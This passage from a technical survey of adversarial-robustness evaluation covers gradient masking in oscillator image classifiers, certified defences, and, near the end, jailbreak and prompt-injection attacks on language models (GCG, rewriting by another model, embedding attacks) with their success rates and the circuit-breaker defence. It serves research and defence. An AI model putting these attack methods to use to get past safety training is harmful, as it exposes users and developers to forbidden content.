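Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), the method in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, trains the same kind of network in two stages. *Neuroscience-Inspired Encoding and Learning* proposed a similar combination earlier, motivated partly by brain imaging.

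The first stage uses no labels. The network receives two randomly altered views of each image and learns to predict its internal representation of one view from the other. A copy of the network, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the original's, provides a more stable target. This copy is the starting point for the second stage, which adds a classification layer and trains on labelled images with the usual cross-entropy loss. Each stage lasts 400 passes through the data.

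The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly at 8/255. The plain network is a rerun of Miyato and colleagues' design without the first stage.

| Attack | Plain oscillator network | OPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.99 | 86.81 |
| Randomised AutoAttack, 20 EOT samples | 64.98 | 76.63 |
| PGD, 10 steps | – | 79.80 |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 77.90 |
| PGD, 50 steps | – | 76.51 |
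| PGD, 100 steps | – | 76.10 |
| Square Attack | – | 81.81 |
| PGD examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 67.05 | 70.59 |

The 76.63% is an average over five trained networks, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. On CIFAR-100, OPL scored 50.44% under the same attack. The pretraining does not protect an ordinary ResNet-50, whose robust accuracy was 0.17% with the pretraining and 0.31% without.

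### What the checks show

OPL fails the transfer check. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50, with no access to OPL, reduced its accuracy to 70.59%, about six points lower than randomised AutoAttack did with full access. The gap is about eight times the standard deviation between trained networks. OPL's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%, and the white-box attacks missed some adversarial examples.

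The same thing happened under an L2 budget of 0.5. Transferred examples left 78.52% accuracy and 100-step PGD left 82.11%.

Combining the attacks would probably lower OPL's accuracy further. Transferred examples lowered it by 16.2 points from its clean level, and 100-step PGD lowered it by 10.7. Accuracy against both together would stay at 70.6% if PGD succeeded only on images where the transfer attack also succeeded, and would fall to 59.9% if the two succeeded on entirely different images. The paper does not compare the attacks image by image.

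PGD's convergence is only weak evidence that OPL avoids gradient masking. Going from 50 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the attack had nearly converged, but to an accuracy at least five points too high. The steady fall from 79.80% to 76.10% is consistent with informative gradients, as the paper says, but a masked network can show the same pattern if PGD gets stuck at a low local maximum of the loss for many of the images.

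The Square Attack result is weaker evidence against gradient masking than it looks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports that Square Attack did worse than AutoAttack, and calls the opposite order "a canonical signature of gradient masking". *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses the same comparison to support an adversarially trained network. But Square Attack tends to do badly against randomised networks such as OPL, whatever the quality of their gradients. The transfer attack, which doesn't query OPL while it searches, produced the order that the first paper describes as a sign of masking.

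A weak Square Attack result can be misleading. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) tested their own diffusion-purification defence with several attacks. Square Attack left 89.38% accuracy and AutoAttack left 70.47%. That order is supposed to suggest that gradients are not masked, but PGD with EOT cut accuracy to 55.82%.

The paper acknowledges that the transfer result is lower and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce OPL's robust accuracy. It still uses 76.63% as the headline figure.

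#### The effect of pretraining

The plain oscillator network passes the transfer check by only two points, with 64.98% accuracy under the white-box attack and 67.05% on transferred examples. Pretraining raised white-box accuracy by 11.7 points but transfer accuracy by only 3.5, and 1.8 points of each gain could reflect higher accuracy on unaltered images.

The white-box attack fooled the plain network on 24% of the images it had classified correctly, and OPL on 12%. Transferred examples fooled them on 21% and 19%. If pretraining had made the network much more robust, it would probably resist both kinds of attack better. The figures fit better with the explanation that pretraining mainly made the gradients harder to follow, although a real improvement against the hardest perturbations might not show up equally in a transfer test.

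### How good was the white-box attack?

The randomised version of AutoAttack contains only the two APGD attacks. *ADBM* (2024) suggests that random variation in the scores can disrupt the rule APGD uses to adjust its step size. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports a fault in the code, which accepts an adversarial example after a single wrong answer, even though a random network may give one by chance. Requiring 20 evaluations of each candidate lowered the measured accuracy of three purification defences by 6 to 11 points at 8/255.

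*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* cites Lee and Kim to support its use of randomised AutoAttack, but Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT. The accuracy of DiffPure, a purification defence, was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT.

OPL's PGD and AutoAttack scores are within a point of each other, so it does not show that pattern. A fault specific to AutoAttack is therefore less likely to explain the result. But the PGD attack on OPL was lighter than Lee and Kim's. It averaged five random draws per step for up to 100 steps, while theirs averaged 20 draws per step for 200 steps.

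The number of draws needs its own test. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, increased the number until accuracy stopped falling, and used 20. The OPL evaluation used 20 as a default and reports no such search. Such a search would not be enough on its own, because averaging can't correct a gradient that is computed incorrectly. Lee and Kim reduced DiffPure's accuracy under PGD from 74.38% to 46.84% by changing how they computed the gradient.

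#### A version without randomness

An appendix to the OPL paper lists a network that starts its oscillators from fixed states. It correctly classified 85.25% of unaltered images and 76.81% of attacked images, about the same as the version with random starting states. Its pretraining settings were slightly different, so the comparison isn't exact, but random starting states don't seem to be why the attack fails. If OPL masks its gradients, the cause is probably how the oscillators update.

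*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that, by contrast, fixing DiffPure's noise lowered its measured robustness from 88% to 67%.

The fixed version of OPL would be much easier to evaluate, because an evaluator could run all four AutoAttack components on it and random scores would no longer interfere with Square Attack. It would also meet one of RobustBench's entry rules, that a model must always give the same output for a given image, according to a copy of the leaderboard's guidelines on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The paper gives no Square Attack or transfer results for this version.

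### Dimension two and dimension four

In all the robust networks, each oscillator has two dimensions, so it is an arrow turning in a circle. Networks with four-dimensional oscillators are not robust. The table lists this result and several other comparisons from the two papers, all on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Network | No attack | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| OPL, N = 2 | 86.81 | 76.63 |
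| OPL, N = 4 | 92.06 | 0.03 |
| Miyato and colleagues, with attention, N = 2 | 91.23 | 51.56 |
| Miyato and colleagues, with attention, N = 4 | 93.51 | 0.00 |
| Miyato and colleagues, N = 2, in a separate test | 84.6 | 64.9 |
| The same, without the right-angle step | 89.9 | 0.1 |

The attack therefore works on oscillator networks in general, even ones with random starting states. It fails only when N is 2 and the update includes the right-angle step.

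One reading is that two-dimensional oscillators are robust and the other versions aren't. The OPL paper conjectures that two-dimensional oscillators are so tightly coupled that no single feature can shift in the direction an attack pushes it, while four-dimensional ones give it enough freedom to shift. Accuracy on unaltered images lends this reading some support, because it rises whenever the robustness disappears, and adversarially trained networks usually show a similar trade-off.

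Alternatively, all these networks may be fragile, with the two-dimensional update hiding the gradient from the attack. The lower accuracy on unaltered images also fits this explanation, since an update that discards information could hurt both the classifier and the attack.

#### A possible cause of masking

The update rule suggests how masking could arise, though neither paper tests this. In two dimensions, there are only two directions at right angles to an oscillator, clockwise and anticlockwise. Let s be the strength of the pull in the anticlockwise direction and ω the natural rotation. Each update then turns the oscillator by an angle of

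arctan( γ(ω + s) )

This angle never reaches 90°. If γ(ω + s) is 10, the oscillator turns by 84°, and doubling it to 20 adds only 3°. When the pull is large, the gradient is therefore almost zero, as with the very confident outputs described earlier. When the pull is close to zero, a small change can reverse the direction of the turn.

In four dimensions, infinitely many directions are at right angles to the oscillator. A strong pull still turns it by almost 90°, but the direction of the turn changes smoothly with the direction of the pull. At a strength of 10, a small sideways change in the pull moves the oscillator about ten times as far as a similar change could in two dimensions. The network applies nine updates in a row, so the difference in the gradient could become very large. Leaving out the right-angle step has a similar effect, because a strong pull then aligns the oscillator with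 the pull.

This would explain both collapses in the table and fit Miyato and colleagues' observation that two-dimensional oscillators fluctuate noisily from one step to the next. The explanation depends on the pulls being large compared with 1/γ, which someone would have to measure.

Even if the account is right, some of the robustness could be real. An oscillator that ignores small changes in a large pull resists small perturbations, as the digit classifier that turns every pixel black or white does. The network's robustness would depend on how many pulls are close enough to zero for an attacker to reverse.

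*Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) attributes the robustness of its oscillating spiking neurons partly to gradients so steep that they make attacks less effective. These neurons work differently from those of Miyato and colleagues, so the paper shows only that oscillating neurons can interfere with gradients.

#### Two networks with the same settings

Another pair of results in the OPL appendix is hard to explain. Two networks have identical listed settings, including two dimensions, and classify 87.91% and 89.61% of unaltered images correctly. Under attack, one keeps 75.85% accuracy and the other 30.13%.

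This may be a mistake in the table. If it isn't, chance differences in training can remove more than half of the measured robustness, which is surprising because the five networks behind the main result varied so little. Real robustness and masking could both be unstable in this way.

The appendix also gives two lengths for pretraining, 700 passes in one place and 400 in others. In its list of trial runs, the network with the headline clean accuracy of 86.81% was pretrained for 700 passes and has a robust accuracy of 77.66%. The difference from 76.63% is small, but anyone repeating the evaluation would need to know which network to test.

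Both groups also chose the dimension of their oscillators partly by robust accuracy. Miyato and colleagues used four-dimensional oscillators for finding objects and solving Sudoku, where two-dimensional ones worked badly, but they used two-dimensional ones for robustness. If two-dimensional oscillators mask gradients, choosing by AutoAttack score would have favoured them.

### Tests that could settle the question

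The four-dimensional network could supply much better transferred examples than the ResNet-50 did, because it has nearly the same architecture and training as OPL and AutoAttack defeats it on almost every image. An evaluator could make adversarial examples on it, check that they also fool a second four-dimensional network, and then try them on the two-dimensional network. If its accuracy fell far below 70.59%, most of the reported robustness would be due to masking. Otherwise, the result would be harder to interpret, because the two networks may rely on different features. The network with 30.13% robust accuracy would be an even closer match, if its listed settings are correct.

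For the random version, the evaluator should raise the number of EOT samples from 20 to at least 100 and keep raising it until accuracy stops falling. Extra samples would make no difference for the fixed version, but averaging gradients over slightly altered copies of the image might help, as it did against k-winners-take-all.

If the right-angle step does hide the gradient, the natural attack is BPDA with that step left out of the backward pass. This attack needs no retraining. If it found adversarial examples that caused a large drop in accuracy, the result would also show that the step was hiding the gradient.

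No independent group seems to have run any of these tests on OPL. The rerun of Miyato and colleagues' network scored 64.98%, close to one of their own results (64.9%), but it used the same kind of attack, so it confirms their measurement but not the network's robustness. OPL's code is public and all its experiments ran on a single graphics card, so most research groups should be able to re-evaluate it.

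## Robustness proved without running an attack

Every robust accuracy figure for the oscillator network was measured by running an attack, so a better attack could lower it. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes a network's prediction on a given image. The proof holds even for perturbations that no attack would find, so useless gradients cannot inflate the share of images with a certificate.

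On the toy classifier that rounds its input to two decimals, PGD failed at 0.52 with a budget of 0.03 because the derivative was zero. A certifier instead computes the range of rounded values that inputs within the budget can produce, which doesn't require a derivative. For 0.52, the range is 0.49 to 0.55, which includes values on both sides of the boundary, so the certifier issues no certificate. For 0.60, the range is 0.57 to 0.63, and all of those values are classified as "bright", so the certifier certifies the answer.

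Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that a certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that a network classifies correctly and with a certificate. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

### Reading the gap between proof and attack

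When both bounds are available for one network, the gap between them limits how much an attack could have overstated its robustness. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured both in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, using pairs of seven-layer networks with the same design. The teacher had ordinary adversarial training, while the student learned partly from the teacher and partly from a loss that makes robustness easier to prove. The table gives percentages of test images.

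| Dataset and L∞ budget | Network | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43 | 93.83 | about 0 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | Student | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |

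The CIFAR-10 student's true robust accuracy at 8/255 lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so gradient masking could have inflated its AutoAttack score by at most 0.85 percentage points.

The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between roughly 0% and 41.99%. The gap could mean that AutoAttack missed adversarial examples or that the proofs were too hard to find. Adversarially trained networks generally have wide gaps, so a wide gap is poor evidence of masking. The lower figure is extrapolated from the first ten images. The verifier failed on all ten, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each, and Melis and colleagues stopped there.

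On handwritten digits, the student's lower bound (93.98%) is above the teacher's upper bound (93.83%). If the verifier is correct, the student is more robust than the teacher on these images, and no future attack can reverse that.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g, that takes a vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs f on each, and answers with the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that g's answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

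R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability that f gives the top class on a noisy copy, and p_B is an upper bound for any other class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Setting p_B = 1 − p_A simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33, so R is about 0.58.

The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with p_A. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the perturbation δ, and moving the image by δ lowers the top class's probability to

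Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the example, a perturbation of 0.25 would lower it from 99% to 91% at worst. It reaches 50% only when ‖δ‖₂ equals R.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, not even that it has a gradient or is deterministic. Someone could therefore smooth the oscillator network and certify the result. The certificate would apply to the smoothed version, not the original network, and would be useful only if the original usually classified noisy images correctly.

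#### From L2 to L∞

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount produces an L2 change √3072 (about 55) times that amount. An L2 radius of 0.58 therefore protects against L∞ changes of only up to about 0.0105, or 2.7/255. In its review of smoothing, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) nevertheless says that this kind of conversion gives state-of-the-art L∞ certificates.

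Covering the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 would require a certified L2 radius of 1.74. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ, even if f gives the same answer for every copy. The noise would then need a standard deviation σ of at least 0.46, almost half the pixel range.

#### Training the classifier inside

Cohen and colleagues trained f on images with Gaussian noise and used no attacks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) collects results that show the effect of training with noise on three earlier smoothing methods. At an L1 radius of 0.5, they certified 10–13% of CIFAR-10 images without it, which is close to chance, and 56–70% with it.

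A denoiser can replace some of that training. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, a pretrained diffusion model cleans each noisy copy of the input in one step, and an ordinary pretrained classifier labels it. Diffusion purification, which performed poorly against Kassis and colleagues' attacks, uses the same components. Denoised smoothing adds a vote over many copies and a proof about that vote, so attacks on the gradients can't invalidate its certificates.

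Some smoothing methods do train on attacks. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the one-step denoiser returns images that differ from natural ones. They used a search like PGD to find the noise that most confused the classifier, then trained on it. Their certificates are as valid as those of an attack-free method, because the proof doesn't depend on how f was trained.

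#### Sampling and confidence

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, so they certified only 500 ImageNet images. At that speed, the full validation set of 50,000 would have taken 64 days. Small samples are still common. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, certified 250 images, which leaves a margin of error of up to six percentage points. The Laplace-bridged method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, and its developers report a nearly tenfold speed-up.

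Answering without a certificate takes less computation, but g abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius that splits the vote almost evenly, which may make g abstain but never makes its answer wrong.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

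A network has Lipschitz constant L if its scores never change by more than L times the change in the image:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

A certificate follows from this bound and the margin M, the gap between the highest score and the next. To change the answer, an attacker has to lower the top score by some amount a and raise another by b, with a + b at least M. If both norms are L2, then a² + b² is at most (L‖δ‖₂)². The sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, and it is then √2 · L‖δ‖₂. The answer therefore cannot change while

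‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · L)

With L∞ norms, each score can change by at most L‖δ‖∞, so the radius is M/(2L). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, covers the general case.

Multiplying every logit by 100, which is roughly what defensive distillation does, doesn't change this radius because it multiplies both M and L by 100.

Smoothing is closely related, because applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Brau and colleagues recover the smoothing radius from this constant.

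#### Keeping the constant small

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For an ordinary network, this product is usually far too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers can double a change, the bound is about a million, and a margin of 10 would give a radius of 0.000007.

Designers therefore build networks in which each layer has a constant of 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Some methods add a penalty that pushes the constant towards 1, but training may not reach exactly 1. Others compute the matrix from free parameters with a formula that always gives a constant of 1. For example, for any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths. A third group changes the training updates so that the matrix stays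 orthogonal.

A small constant isn't enough, because a network with tiny margins has tiny certificates. The loss has to reward large margins too, for example

max( 0, √2 · Lε − M )

When L is 1 and the L2 budget is 108/255, this loss falls to zero once the correct class leads by 0.60. Training needs only clean images. The gradient and curvature penalties described earlier also reduce a network's sensitivity, but they act at or near the training images, while this bound holds everywhere.

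Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1, both around a CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. The other network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

The approach doesn't suit every architecture. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

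### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works through the network layer by layer, computing a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value over all allowed images. At a layer with weights, it passes the centres of the intervals through as usual and multiplies their half-widths by the absolute values of the weights.

Take a network with two inputs, 0.6 and 0.3, and an L∞ budget of 0.1. The first input can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4. Suppose the hidden layer computes

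h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Before the ReLU, h₁ has a centre of 0.9 and a half-width of (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 0.6 and 1.2. The centre of h₂ is 0.3 and its half-width is 0.2, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. ReLU does not change either interval because neither contains negative numbers. If the correct class leads by h₁ − h₂, the lead is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which certifies the prediction.

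At a budget of 0.15, the intervals widen to 0.45–1.35 and 0–0.6. The lower bound on the lead is now −0.15, so IBP can't certify the answer. But no attack could succeed, because h₁ − h₂ simplifies to x₁ here and x₁ is at least 0.45. IBP's bound is too loose because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single input produces both.

#### Training with the bound

Training can compute the loss from the lowest possible lead instead of the actual one. This loss is at least as high as the worst loss within the budget, so reducing it to a given level keeps the worst loss at or below that level. Adversarial training has no such guarantee, so it can converge to the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described.

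After training, researchers usually certify the network with a slower, more precise verifier. It computes tighter bounds and, if those still aren't tight enough, splits the problem into smaller cases. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so verification time can grow very quickly with network size. If the verifier runs out of time, the image counts as uncertified, which can only lower the score.

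#### Methods that add attacks

Many recent certified training methods do use attacks. SABR runs PGD to choose a small region of the perturbation budget and propagates intervals for only that region. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on PGD examples, and Melis and colleagues' method is similar. The training losses of these methods do not bound the worst case, so the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier.

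Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods with equal effort in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. The table gives one of their CIFAR-10 settings for each method and budget, chosen here for high certified accuracy.

| Training | Uses PGD | No attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | No attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | No | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
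| CROWN-IBP (tighter bounds) | No | 76.33 | 60.94 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| SABR | Yes | 80.15 | 64.44 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | Yes | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |

At 2/255, the methods that use PGD certify about four points more than the better attack-free method. At 8/255, they certify no more than plain IBP, though they classify a few more unaltered images correctly. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large perturbation budgets has stalled.

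They also found that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and they did the same in their main experiments to keep the results comparable. Their results were worse when they tuned on separate images. Tuning on the test set doesn't invalidate any certificate, but it makes the certified share an overestimate for new images.

### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

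*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales Lipschitz networks to two billion parameters and reports their strongest recent L2 results. The next table compares these with the best L∞ results. Because each certificate is proved for a single norm, the fifth column converts each budget into the L∞ change it also covers, assuming 224 × 224 ImageNet images. The last column gives the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under L∞ attacks.

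| Dataset and certified budget | Network | No attack | Certified | L∞ change covered | Adversarially trained, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2 | 65.1 | 2/255 | 72.4 at 2/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8 | 40.4 | 8/255 | 42.0 and about 74 at 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7 | 81.7 | 0.65/255 | – |
| CIFAR-10, L2 108/255 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7 | 55.8 | 1.95/255 | 72.4 at 2/255 |
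| ImageNet, L2 36/255 | Hu and colleagues | 57.0 | 41.2 | 0.09/255 | – |
| ImageNet, L2 1 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0 | 22.4 | 0.66/255 | 72.5 at 1/255 |

Melis and colleagues still list SortNet, a specialised network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, as the best at 8/255. The 72.4% and 42.0% are their teachers' scores, and the 72.5% is from the Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained adversarially.

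Brau and colleagues give the 74% figure as the state of the art for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They don't state the perturbation budget, but it is probably 8/255, since the figure matches the 73.71% quoted in the oscillator paper. The 34-point difference from SortNet is between two different networks, so it doesn't measure uncertainty about either one. Much of it may reflect scale, since the 74% network trained on 300 million generated images. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.4% is less than two points below the accuracy that Melis and colleagues' small teacher has under attack.

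More data helps certified networks too. When Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training set of a 256-million-parameter network, its certified accuracy at 108/255 rose from 43.3% to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the training data adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1, smoothing did better in 2019 than LipNeXt does now. Cohen and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy, with 57% accuracy on unaltered images, and Hedayatnia and colleagues report that their method improves on earlier smoothing results. But LipNeXt needs only one pass through the network, while smoothing needs about 100,000, and LipNeXt's guarantee has no sampling error.

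Certification often reduces ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues' student was 20 points less accurate than its teacher on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, although it lost only about five points under AutoAttack. With smoothing, accuracy falls as the noise increases. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, ImageNet accuracy fell from 67% with σ at 0.25 to 44% with σ at 1.

### When a certificate is wrong

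The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the software may contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of GloRo, a published method for certifying Lipschitz networks. The auditors exploited flaws in its reference code to produce a digit classifier that had certificates for 98.42% of test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, even though many adversarial examples existed within that distance.

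The power method, a common way to estimate Lipschitz constants, carries a similar risk. It approaches a matrix's largest stretch from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the radius too large. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this problem.

Low-precision arithmetic can also break a proof's assumptions. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers and an approximate matrix exponential, and restores orthogonality, up to rounding, only once per pass through the data. If each of 32 layers stretched its input by 0.5% more than the proof assumes, the network's true Lipschitz constant could be up to 17% higher than the stated one, and the certified radii could be too large by the same proportion.

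Attacks are therefore still useful for checking certified networks. If an attack finds an adversarial example inside a certified radius, then the certifier is wrong, one of its assumptions is false, or, with smoothing, the image is one of the rare errors that the confidence level allows.

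## Language-model defences that do not train on attacks

A certificate needs a precise limit on what the attacker may change. Attacks on language models usually have no such limit, because developers want a model to withhold harmful content however someone words the request. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore see little hope of building defences on principled foundations, which means evaluators must rely on attacks to test them. The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

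Some language-model defences leave attacks out of training, and they raise the same doubt about gradient masking as similar image defences. A failed attack is even weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images, because gradient attacks often do badly even on language models with no special defence.

### Why gradients are less useful on text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each one into a vector called an embedding. The model is differentiable with respect to the embeddings, but someone who can only type text has to replace whole tokens. If e is the current token's embedding and e′ a possible replacement's, the gradient gives the estimate

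L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇ₑL

where L is a loss that falls as the attacker's preferred response becomes more likely. As with images, curvature makes this estimate less accurate over longer distances. PGD on an image can take smaller steps, but a text attack can't, because there is no word halfway between two words. The gradient therefore only suggests which swaps to try, and the attack has to run the model to find out which of them work.

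Attacks that use gradients in this way vary widely in how often they succeed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) compared four at making the chatbot Vicuna-7B output particular strings. Three existing methods succeeded on 0%, 0% and 25% of the strings, and a new one called GCG on 88%. The best of the older methods used the same gradient estimate as GCG and differed mainly in how it chose which token to change.

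A month earlier, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) had shown in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that the attacks of the time were too weak to measure robustness. The researchers used brute force to find prompts that made the small model GPT-2 produce a rare output, then checked whether two attacks could find such prompts. The attacks succeeded in 11% and 3% of cases, and in only 31% and 10% when they could change ten times as many tokens. On chatbots that also accept images, using PGD to alter the image produced toxic text every time.

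GCG still gains little from the gradient in some settings. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it carried out office tasks. On two groups of tasks, GCG succeeded about 25% of the time, and a version that proposed tokens at random about 33%. Across all the tasks, a gradient-free search in which GPT-5 wrote and revised the injections succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 24% for GCG.

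*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap for jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, which did include adversarial prompts.

| Model | GCG | Rewriting by another language model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 98 | 86 |
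| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67 | 75 | 83 |

The safety training made the model much easier to attack with GCG but harder to attack with the rewriting attack. GCG ran for only ten steps, compared with 500 in the 2023 tests, so a longer run might change its scores considerably. The first row would be a strong sign of masked gradients on an image classifier, but on a language model it may only reflect how hard it is to search over text.

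### Circuit breakers

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still produce harmful text if a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed interfering with that ability directly, as an alternative to adversarial training. They change the model's internal representations, the vectors its layers compute as it processes text. They argue that the representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on which attack elicited it, so training needs examples of harmful outputs but not of attacks.

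The training data has two parts: a circuit breaker set of harmful text, and a retain set of ordinary conversations and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues remove the user's requests from the circuit breaker set and keep only the harmful answers, so that the request doesn't trigger a refusal. For Llama-3, the retain set also contains examples of proper refusals.

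Training adjusts a small number of added weights and compares the result with a frozen copy of the original model. If r(x) is the original representation of a text x and r′(x) the new one, the two losses are

rerouting loss = max( 0, cos( r(x), r′(x) ) ), for x in the circuit breaker set

retain loss = ‖r(x) − r′(x)‖₂, for x in the retain set

The rerouting loss is 1 when the two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising it turns the representation of harmful text away from its original direction. The maximum with zero keeps the loss at 0 beyond a right angle, so the loss gives no reason to turn the representation further. The model then tends to produce incoherent text or a refusal. The retain loss keeps other representations where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses.

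Neither loss includes an attack. But Zou and colleagues chose the method's settings using a fixed set of attack prompts from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, so attacks influenced which version they kept.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with. The embedding attack sets the input embeddings directly, so they need not match real tokens.

| Attack | Mistral, original | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, circuit breakers |
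|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The adversarially trained model resisted GCG, the attack it was trained against, well but did much worse against several others, a weakness Zou and colleagues wanted to avoid. It also lost more of its general ability than the circuit-breaker version did. On a conversation benchmark, it scored 6.00, compared with 7.53 for the circuit-breaker version and 7.60 for the original Mistral.

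Zou and colleagues limit their claim about circuit breakers to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce. Circuit breakers wouldn't protect an image classifier, because no class label is harmful in itself.

#### The re-evaluation

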